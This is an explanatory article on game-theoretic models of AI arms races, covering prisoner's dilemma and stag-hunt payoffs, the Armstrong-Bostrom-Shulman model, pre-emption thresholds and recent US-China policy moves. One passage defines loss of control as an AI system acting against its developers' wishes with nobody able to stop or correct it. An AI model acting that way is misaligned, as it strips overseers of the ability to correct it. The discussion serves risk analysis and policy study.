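# How Safety and Ethical Costs in Arms-Race Models Change the Incentive to Rush AI

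## Race games and the costs that can be added to them

Arms-race models of AI development are simple mathematical games in which two or more developers compete to build a powerful AI system first, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. Researchers solve such a game by finding the choices that would remain stable once every developer had taken the others' choices into account. The players can be companies, states or research teams, and the mathematics is much the same for each. Adding a cost for rushing interests people who worry about AI safety because a developer that would suffer from a disaster may or may not slow down voluntarily.

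The question became public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow AI capabilities enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. Several rival executives voiced support. One obstacle, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is that each firm may think that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

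### Players, prize and speed

A race game needs at least two players and a prize that is worth more to whoever arrives first. The first-mover advantage is the difference between the winner's and the loser's payoffs. Economists were modelling research races by about 1980, but Fudenberg and Koh note that the research in those early models endangered nobody. AI race games add that danger and let each player choose whether to rush, which means developing faster with less safety, or to show restraint, which means developing more slowly with more safety.

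In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), safety precautions take time and money. A careful developer pays a fee in every round of work and moves at speed 1, while a careless one pays nothing and moves faster. At speed 1.5, the careless developer finishes in 60 rounds a project that takes the careful one 90. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) derives the same trade-off between safety and speed from a budget, because a firm cannot spend the same money on both going faster and making the system safe.

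The trade-off between safety and speed predates AI. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay while scientists did more calculations and tests. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the government went ahead partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb.

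### Three small games

The central idea in solving these games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe two countries that each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose, for illustration, that they choose whether to rush, and that arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second is worth 2. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one rushes, its chance rises to 75 per cent. In each cell of the table, Country 1's expected payoff comes first.

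| No catastrophe | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 6, 6 | 4, 8 |
| **Country 1 rushes** | 8, 4 | 6, 6 |

If both countries hold back, either could raise its payoff from 6 to 8 by rushing, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. Mutual rushing is, because a country that backed out alone would see its payoff fall from 6 to 4. Both therefore rush, and as long as rushing is harmless, each still expects 6, the same as under mutual restraint.

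Now add a catastrophe that costs both countries 1 if either of them rushes.

| Catastrophe costs 1 | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 rushes** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by rushing whatever its rival does. Rushing brings 7 instead of 6 if the rival shows restraint, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival rushes. Both countries therefore rush and get 5 each, though restraint by both would have given them 6 each. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it after two suspects, questioned separately, who each do better by betraying the other.

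With a catastrophe cost of 3, the structure changes.

| Catastrophe costs 3 | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1 rushes** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country that expects its rival to hold back now does better by holding back as well (a payoff of 6 rather than 5). But a country that expects its rival to rush should still rush (3 rather than 1), because in this game one rusher is enough to impose the full cost on both, and coming second adds to the loss. Mutual restraint and mutual rushing are therefore both stable. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which each side's best choice is to match the other. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game".

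*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the nuclear arms race involves both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Building the weapons can be a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by arming whether or not the other does, but if both arm, they have spent money on a standoff. Firing the weapons is closer to a stag hunt, as long as each side could retaliate after an attack. Neither side wants to strike a peaceful opponent, but a side that is sure it will be attacked would rather strike too, to reduce the damage. An agreement in a stag hunt needs assurance that the other side is complying, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side would want to cheat even with perfect assurance.

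### Four costs and who bears them

The examples so far include only one kind of cost, which both countries bear together. Modellers can add other kinds, and much of the disagreement in this literature depends on which kind each author has in mind.

| Cost | Who bears it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Private setback | Only the developer that took the risk | An accident in its own unsafe development |
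| Shared catastrophe cost | Every player, whoever caused it | A disaster from any player's unsafe development |
| Ethical cost | A player with scruples, or one that answers to people who have them | The act of rushing, or harm that the player causes |
| Imposed penalty | The developer that an outside body holds responsible | Detection of unsafe conduct, or proof of the damage |

Han and colleagues include both a private setback and an imposed penalty in the same game. A developer that cuts corners may lose everything it has earned, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which it did so, while its careful rival keeps its earnings. In each round, the careless developer may also be found out, in which case it earns nothing for that round. Hiding its conduct would protect it from this penalty but would not reduce the risk of a setback.

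Fudenberg and Koh instead model a catastrophe that both firms share. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed safety knowledge, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The danger can grow as the gap widens. Of the two firms' positions, only the leader's affects the risk, so a cautious firm that has fallen behind can still lose all its future profits because its rival rushed.

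Ethical cost is harder to define because it depends on what a player cares about. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profit. They remark that firms that also cared about society's losses would find restraint easier to sustain, and that the range of conditions under which both always race would shrink. In that case, the ethical cost is attached to the harm. It could instead be attached to the act, if a developer (or its staff, or its voters) thought it wrong to gamble with other people's lives even when no harm resulted. A cost of 4 attached to the act counts in full, whereas the same cost attached to a harm with a one-in-ten chance has an expected value of 0.4.

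Loss of control and accidental escalation are the two catastrophes that most motivate these models. Loss of control is an outcome in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes cases where regaining control would be possible but extremely costly, and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Accidental escalation is a conflict that grows through error, false alarm or the speed of machines, although no side chose it. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recalls that Cold War policymakers worried about malfunctioning weapons, false warnings of attack and officers acting without orders. Accidental escalation requires at least two sides, whereas a developer with no rivals could still lose control of its system. Escalation can also happen when every machine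 does what its operators built it to do.

### The first formal model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first formal model of an AI race. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University released it as a report, and a journal published it in 2016. Abraham and colleagues call its framework foundational.

In the model, each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and builds the first AI. The project succeeds with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

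If a team with capability 0.8 chooses safety 0.5 and a weaker rival with capability 0.6 chooses safety 0.2, their scores (capability minus safety) are 0.3 and 0.4. The weaker team wins, and its AI then has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The stronger team could have won by lowering its safety below 0.4. Teams have less reason to cut safety when the maximum capability, µ, is large, because differences in capability then outweigh anything they could gain by doing so. When µ is close to zero, capability hardly matters, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

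A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret e = 0.4 to mean that a team regards another's victory as 40 per cent as bad as disaster. Enmity need not involve hatred. For example, a firm that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second could have high enmity towards a competitor it likes.

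The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it has made its own project riskier by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. The two balance when

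s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if µ is at least en. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

The race to the bottom therefore often stops before safety reaches zero. As safety falls, winning is worth less because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster and lose the prize, and at some point a further cut no longer benefits the team. That point depends heavily on enmity and the number of teams. With µ = 1 and complete enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60 per cent with five.

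Less enmity means less danger in every version of the model. The effect of numbers has an exception. If each team knows its own capability and nobody else's, extra teams increase the danger when µ is low but can reduce it when µ is high. Only weak teams take large risks in that version, and in a big field a weak team seldom wins. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 1, the authors' formula gives a disaster risk of about 56 per cent for two teams and 72 per cent for five. At µ = 4 the order flips, to 4.7 and 4.0 per cent. (The model also has the odd implication that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities.)

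Armstrong and colleagues conclude that rivals should build trust, share discoveries or merge. Bova and colleagues worked out another way to lower enmity: every firm pledges in advance to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes, so losing the race matters less. If firms pledge half, and mind the donations 40 per cent as much as they would mind a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625. In the two-team case with µ = 1 and no information, this lowers the risk from 50 per cent to 20 per cent.

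This model is very simple, and one of its assumptions, that the top score always wins, seems fragile because research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed instead that a higher score only improves the odds of winning. In their version of the no-information case, safety still falls as enmity or the number of competitors rises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, using a quite different model, also found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases both total speed and the risk of doom. The direction of these effects seems fairly robust, but the percentages are less reliable because nobody knows the value of µ for AI.

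A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, raised a different objection. Each team in the model chooses its safety level once and keeps it until the AI is built, but the leaders of a real laboratory might invest far more in safety if they came to believe that their current work could kill everyone. The objection matters most for the strange result about information, because learning how close they are to success might be what changes the leaders' minds.

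The treatment of disaster matters more for what followed. The scale is fixed at 0 for disaster and 1 for winning, so the model has no separate number for how bad the disaster is, and a worse one can appear only as lower enmity. A team that values winning at 10, a rival's victory at 2 and disaster at 0 has an enmity of 0.8. If it values disaster at −30 instead and the other values stay the same, its enmity is 0.2. With two teams and µ = 1, that change alone lowers the no-information risk from 37.5 per cent to zero.

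A complete enemy values both a disaster and a rival's success at 0, so a disaster is no worse for it than losing the race. Its only reason for caution is that a disaster would spoil its own victory. Some governments might come close to thinking this way. Officials who found it unacceptable to lag behind a rival could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but leave them out of their model. Later models no longer treat disaster and defeat as equally bad. In Abraham and colleagues' game, catastrophe has a separate cost with no upper limit, which can exceed everything a country hopes to gain by coming first.

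## The view that a large enough catastrophe makes restraint rational

If a catastrophe would harm a country more than rushing could benefit it, even a selfish country has a reason to hold back. This idea is hopeful because it requires no goodwill between rivals, but each must fear the catastrophe enough and expect the other to hold back too.

### The threshold in the RAND model

Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, worked out how large the danger has to be for restraint to be rational. The small games above, with prizes of 10 and 2, are special cases of their simplest model. In that model, exactly one of two countries builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. That country receives a prize of A. The other country can adopt the technology later, so it receives a smaller but still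 positive prize, B.

As before, countries that make the same choice are equally likely to come first. If only one rushes, the restrained country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either rushes, both lose c, a shared catastrophe cost covering dangers such as an uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers. The game is symmetrical, so the table gives only Country 1's expected payoffs.

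| Country 1's payoff | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country 1 rushes** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose Country 2 restrains. By rushing, Country 1 raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Coming first instead of second is worth A − B, so the expected gain is the product of the two, and the price is c. Rushing pays if

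(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If Country 2 rushes, Country 1 incurs c whether or not it rushes too, so c does not affect its decision. Rushing raises Country 1's chance of coming first from x to 0.5, which is again worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), so it rushes however large c is.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below this threshold and a stag hunt when c is above it. Take A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.2. The threshold is then 0.3 × 60 = 18, and the payoffs on either side of it look like this:

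| Country 1's payoff | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 70 | 70 |
| Country 1 rushes alone | 78 | 58 |
| Country 1 restrains alone | 42 | 22 |
| Both rush | 60 | 40 |

At c = 10, a country that expects its rival to hold back still gains 8 by rushing. At c = 30, rushing would lose it 12, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual rushing is also stable, because a country's payoff would fall from 40 to 22 if it alone backed out.

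The cost c is an expected value, so it depends on both how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be. A 10 per cent chance of losing 180 gives a c of 18, and so does a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,800. The threshold would fall from 18 to 6 if rushing increased speed by less, so that a restrained country still won 40 per cent of the time. Raising the loser's payoff from 40 to 80 would have the same effect.

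But no value of c removes the bad equilibrium. In this model, mutual restraint becomes the only stable outcome if x is above one half, that is, if the careful country is more likely to win. Abraham and colleagues think this is unlikely, although they mention that rushed development could cause accidents and a public backlash that stalls the work.

### A problem of trust

Above the threshold, each country's decision depends on how confident it is that the other will hold back. If p is the probability that it assigns to its rival's restraint, the payoffs in the RAND model imply that restraint is better when

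p > (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c,

or 18/c in the example. With c at 20, a country must be more than 90 per cent sure of its rival. With c at 36 it needs to be only 50 per cent sure, and with c at 180 only 10 per cent. So a greater danger makes mutual restraint possible and then reduces the trust needed to reach it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) make this view central to their case against a race to superintelligence. They call the stag hunt a "trust dilemma" and give an example in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses these last two payoffs, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did.) With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Checks on compliance could therefore be far from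 perfect and still be good enough.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger is so large for the same reason countries usually race, which is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals might go to war to stop the project. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would be about as bad as an accident can get, and even a controlled system might let a handful of people overthrow their own democracy. In the RAND model's terms, their argument implies that whatever raises the prize, A − B, also raises c. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent and acknowledge that a link between them could change the countries' choices. If c grows at least as fast as the prize, a more valuable prize doesn't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

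Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state races anyway. The United States is close to building superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese dominance just as bad as human extinction. A state that cares only about its own survival will then build, since 10 per cent is less than 20. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building below 10 per cent, so its decision depends partly on how much it trusts China not to build.

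*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It replies to people who think an agreement is hopeless. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued in 2024 that governments that took the risks seriously would also realise that a few months' delay might leave them behind permanently. Another, Hunter Ash, pointed out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. So a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50 per cent.

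In the essay's model, nothing happens if neither side builds. If one side builds, it loses control with probability q, and everyone is doomed. Otherwise it wins. Let doom be d times as bad as winning is good. Measured in wins, building while the rival pauses is worth (1 − q) − qd, and pausing is worth 0. Pausing is therefore better when

q > 1/(1 + d).

Ash's 50 per cent threshold is right only if d = 1, meaning doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, a 10 per cent risk is enough to make restraint rational, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and the essay infers from the AI companies' own estimates that an agreement with China should be possible.

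How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this threshold, although it does affect the one in the RAND model. In the RAND model, careful countries are still competing, so one may rush to avoid coming second. In the essay, restraint means that both have stopped, so neither can lose. Losing matters again once a country doubts that its rival will stop. If the risk of doom is 20 per cent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the essay's payoffs imply that a country should stop only if it is sufficiently sure that its rival will too. It must be more than 44 per cent sure if losing is as bad as winning is good, and more than about 71 per cent sure if losing is five times as bad as winning is good.

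One commenter objected that an individual leader may have a much larger prize in mind, because superintelligence could let them live almost forever. The essay's author replied that people in government, at least, don't yet think about AI that way.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The one-shot models cannot include this effect, since neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. If the effect is real, a state that rushes because it distrusts its rival may cause the race it feared.

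Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues in her blog post *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly", however fast people are going. She is responding to the objection that companies are plainly racing. In the RAND model, an observer cannot tell from visible haste whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt in which both sides expect the worst, since both sides rush in either case. Grace's earlier article in Time considers whose payoffs count. Most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors hoping for fame and fortune might care a great deal.

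### Four outcomes in a race to superintelligence

The models so far give the two sides equal strength. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption and ask when each of two states would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence, by which they mean AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all economically relevant work. Their model has four main quantities:

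- The capability gap, Δ, is the lead that the stronger state (the frontrunner) has over the weaker one (the laggard) in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. The unit is the value of a safe win, and C can be greater than 1.
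- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far the stronger state can count on winning.

Each state either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe if it wins, or races, which leaves a 15 per cent risk if it wins. When both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a state that has paused multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^b, where b = 0.15/σ. If the two states are equal and σ = 0.1, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

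A state that "pauses" while the other races still wins 18 per cent of the time. If both pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely. The moratorium in the paper's title is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a ban.

The appendix derives the points at which a state changes its mind. Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state whose rival pauses will pause too if

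C > (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−b))r − 1.

It will pause even though its rival races if

C > (0.85W/0.15)(e^b − 1)r − 1.

Both thresholds rise with the winner's advantage, the speed gained by racing and the rival's strength. The final 1 appears because a racer whose project ends in catastrophe loses its prize as well as suffering C. The second threshold has no counterpart in the RAND model, where a rushing rival imposes c on both countries regardless. Here the risk depends on who wins, so a careful state prevents the disaster if it still beats a racing rival.

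The thresholds together produce four outcomes. The table gives the values of C that lead to each, calculated from these formulas for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1.

| Capability gap | Frontrunner's chance if both choose alike | Both race | A matter of trust | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
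| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call the first outcome "Preemption", because each state races for fear that the other will get there first. The second, "Trust", is a stag hunt. In the last, "Safe Harmony", the danger is so great that mutual pausing is the only stable outcome, which goes further than anything in the RAND model.

The remaining outcome, "Subversion", requires a clear leader. A frontrunner with an 88 per cent chance of winning has little to gain from speed and much to gain from making its likely victory safe. But its caution can give the laggard an opening. By racing while the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, and it considers the risk worth taking as long as C is below 3.6.

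According to Roussel and colleagues, the temptation to race is greatest when the states are evenly matched. The formulas partly support this. When the states are equal, mutual racing remains a possible outcome until C reaches 8.9, far higher than when one side leads. But mutual racing is the only possible outcome over a wider range of C at a gap of 0.1 than at perfect equality.

A smaller prize, W, makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, to 0.2 lowers the second threshold even more, bringing the two to 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then raises a racer's chance of winning to only 68 per cent. The authors interpret σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. In their formula, though, somebody always wins, so σ seems to measure the role of luck in the race.

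The 15 per cent figure is the authors' judgement, informed by surveys of AI researchers. Typical forecasts of the chance of human extinction are around 5 per cent, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes that bad. These surveys asked about AI in general, whereas the model uses the difference in risk between racing and pausing. It assumes that pausing removes all risk, which makes that difference as large as possible. With a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, the first threshold for equal states rises from 1.6 to 2.9. It doesn't rise further because, in this model, a state that gives up less safety also gains less speed.

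These thresholds are still low. In a winner-takes-all race between equals, mutual restraint becomes stable once a state considers the gap between defeat and catastrophe 1.6 times as large as the gap between victory and defeat. Many people would consider extinction much worse than that. But a government that considers defeat as bad as extinction will race, because its C is zero.

### When the two sides see different dangers

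The results so far depend on the cost each side perceives, and in both the RAND model and the model of Roussel and colleagues, the two sides have the same estimate of it. Suppose that in the RAND example, Country 1 believes c is 30 and Country 2 believes it is 10. Country 2 expects a payoff of 78 from rushing alone and 70 from mutual restraint, so it rushes. Country 1 would have preferred mutual restraint, but against a rushing rival it expects 40 from rushing and 22 from holding back, so it rushes too. Mutual restraint is stable only if both estimates exceed 18, so it depends on the estimate of the less worried country.

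Two worried countries may also both rush if neither knows that the other is worried. At c = 30, a country needs to be more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. A government that thought there was a 50 per cent chance its rival was a sceptic would therefore rush, even if the rival was just as worried. This is why Abraham and colleagues want the two countries to establish common knowledge of the risks and find ways to verify each other's commitments. Their one-shot game also doesn't allow a country to respond to a rival's rush, but their repeated version and Fudenberg and Koh's model do.

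Saying that one is worried doesn't help much, because a country gains from its rival's restraint whatever it plans to do itself. With c at 30, that restraint raises the country's payoff from 40 to 58 if it rushes and from 22 to 70 if it restrains. A country that intends to rush therefore has the same reason to talk about danger and cooperation as one that intends to restrain.

Evidence that an AI system is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. A frighteningly capable system might convince a government that c is 30 rather than 15, which alone would put c above the threshold of 18. But if the same system also convinced the government that the gap between winning and losing was 120 rather than 60, the threshold would rise to 36, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner's pessimism depends on this possibility. Katzke and Futerman expect the danger to grow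 at least as fast as the prize, but neither they nor anyone else in this debate gives measurements.

### How worried governments are

Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of AI risk are moving in the right direction. More than 30,000 people signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023 that asked developers to stop training the most powerful AI systems for six months. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The public seemed worried too. In polls from 2023, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and 61 per cent of Americans thought that it posed risks to humanity.

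In October 2023 the Biden administration ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government. The next month, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute. By May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of such institutes. Roussel and colleagues conclude that, if nothing else changes, a moratorium adopted out of self-interest may be closer than most people assume.

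This shows that concern about catastrophe reached governments quickly, but much less about whether that concern is near the threshold. The polls used different questions and mostly date from a single year, so they cannot establish a trend. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and some of the polling they cite. More importantly, none of the government measures required anyone to develop AI more slowly. Sharing test results and founding institutes require little sacrifice, and a country whose c was 10 could do both while continuing to rush. The condition that nothing else changes is also hard to meet. In July 2025, for example, the White House published an AI action plan entitled *Winning the Race*.

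More recent events are mixed. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House in September 2026. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), this was the first time they had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Xi spoke of keeping AI's development "always under human control". Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which suggested that he still opposed new restrictions.

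The two governments did agree to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to create a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would keep competing on AI but had to work together to reduce its risks. By then, plans for the dialogue included sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

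Two rivals that saw no shared danger would have little use for an alert channel, so both governments probably expect that a catastrophe would do them some harm. The channel could also help each learn how worried the other is, which matters in a stag hunt. But neither government agreed to slow down at all. That sacrifice would be much better evidence that they had begun to fear catastrophe more than losing.

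## The view that a shared catastrophe does not slow the race

Pessimists focus on the half of the RAND table in which the rival rushes, where the size of the catastrophe does not affect a country's choice. They think this is the half that matters, because the race is already under way and no country can count on its rival to hold back. If they are right, even accurate warnings about the size of the catastrophe will not slow anyone down.

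### How the shared cost cancels

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher Tan (2026) works out this argument in full, starting from the theory of investment. When an investment is irreversible and might go badly wrong, the standard advice is to wait and learn more, and to wait longer the more there is to lose. A race weakens that advice, because a rival may take the prize in the meantime. Earlier models of such races assumed that a failure harms only the investor, who loses at most what they put in. Tan asks what happens if the failure ruins the rival as well.

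In his model, either of two states can deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of the AI if it works safely.
- I is the investment the leader makes to deploy it.
- s is the chance that the AI is safe.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each state.
- k is the follower's share of V.

With probability s the AI is safe and the two states divide V between them. Otherwise each loses D. The leader's expected payoff is therefore

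(1 − k)sV − (1 − s)D − I,

and the follower's is

ksV − (1 − s)D.

The catastrophe term, (1 − s)D, is the same in both. A state prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's, and subtracting one from the other removes D altogether. What remains is (1 − 2k)sV − I, so leading is better when

V > I/((1 − 2k)s).

This is the pre-emption threshold, above which each state has a reason to act before the other does.

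A state with no rival would ask a different question, which is whether deploying the AI is better than leaving it alone. If nobody deploys, nobody gains or loses anything, so deployment is worthwhile only if the leader's payoff is above zero. That requires

V > (I + (1 − s)D)/((1 − k)s).

Tan calls this the survival threshold, and D is still in it.

Suppose that the investment is 10, the AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, the loser gets no share and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. The pre-emption threshold is 10/0.5 = 20, and the survival threshold is (10 + 50)/0.5 = 120. If the AI is worth 60, the leader can expect to lose 30, so no sensible state would deploy it without a rival. But the follower can expect to lose 50, so each state would rather deploy the AI than let the other do it.

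Two states that had agreed to wait until the AI was worth 120 would struggle to keep that agreement. At a value of 119, a state loses only 0.5 in expectation by deploying, but loses 50 by letting its rival go first. Each would want to deploy at slightly below 120, then slightly below that, and so on down to 20, where leading and following are equally bad and the incentive to deploy first disappears.

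Now raise the cost of catastrophe to 1,000.

| AI value above which... | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| a state deploys to pre-empt its rival | 20 | 20 |
| deployment is worth its expected cost to the leader | 120 | 1,020 |
| deployment is worth its expected cost to both states together | 220 | 2,020 |

Tan calls the range between the pre-emption and survival thresholds the "suicide region". It runs from 20 to 120 when D is 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when D is 1,000. A worse catastrophe doesn't change the states' behaviour, but it greatly widens the range over which that behaviour is jointly irrational. Tan's third proposition subtracts in the wrong order, but its conclusion is correct. The table's last row is higher still because the leader, even when it counts its own loss in full, ignores the equal loss it may inflict on the follower.

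### What does not cancel

The size of the catastrophe drops out of the calculation, but its probability still matters. If the AI had only a 10 per cent chance of being safe, the pre-emption threshold would rise from 20 to 100, because a leader that is likely to cause a disaster is unlikely to collect the prize. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model kept some safety for the same reason. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for policymakers, therefore goes a little too far when it calls ignoring the risk the rational move, since states in the model still care about the chance of winning an AI that works.

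In Tan's model the chance of safety rises with the length of safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Once that chance reaches 90 per cent, the two thresholds in the example (with D at 100) are about 11 and 22, so most of the dangerous range is gone. Patient states would eventually reach that level, but states that pre-empt at the first opportunity cut the research short.

The result also depends on the strong assumption that if a state holds back, its rival deploys anyway and the AI is just as dangerous. A state's own decision to rush therefore adds nothing to the chance of catastrophe. In the RAND model, that holds only if the rival also rushes. Tan accepts that restraint can be stable before a race begins, but he thinks that Abraham and colleagues' game describes that earlier moment and his describes the present one. The main objection to his comparison is that it leaves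 out the possibility that both states keep waiting.

Investment theory predicts delay when a technology is both uncertain and dangerous. Tan believes his model explains why the United States and China instead sped up in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning of extinction. The model fits those facts, but so does an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which both governments think the danger is small. The acceleration is therefore weak evidence that they believed the warnings and raced regardless.

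If the shared cost cancels out, only changing the other terms can slow the race, so Tan recommends penalizing the leader and giving the follower a share of the prize.

### The contrast with nuclear deterrence

Many people expect a large enough shared danger to restrain rivals because they think it did so in the Cold War. Tan replies that waiting had a different payoff then than it does in an AI race. A state that did not launch its missiles could expect to survive, since its rival also feared retaliation. Waiting was therefore worth about zero, and a first strike was tempting only if its payoff was above zero.

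To compare the two cases, Tan reinterprets s as the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and the attacker loses D. Striking is then worth sV − (1 − s)D − I, and a state would strike only if

V > (I + (1 − s)D)/s.

This is the same survival threshold, with no share for the loser. With the numbers used above, a state would strike only if the prize exceeded 120 when D is 100, or 1,020 when D is 1,000. Submarines and hardened silos raise the threshold further by making a successful first strike less likely. With a 10 per cent chance of success and a D of 100, the prize would have to exceed 1,000. Deterrence works in this calculation because the attacker can avoid the damage by doing nothing.

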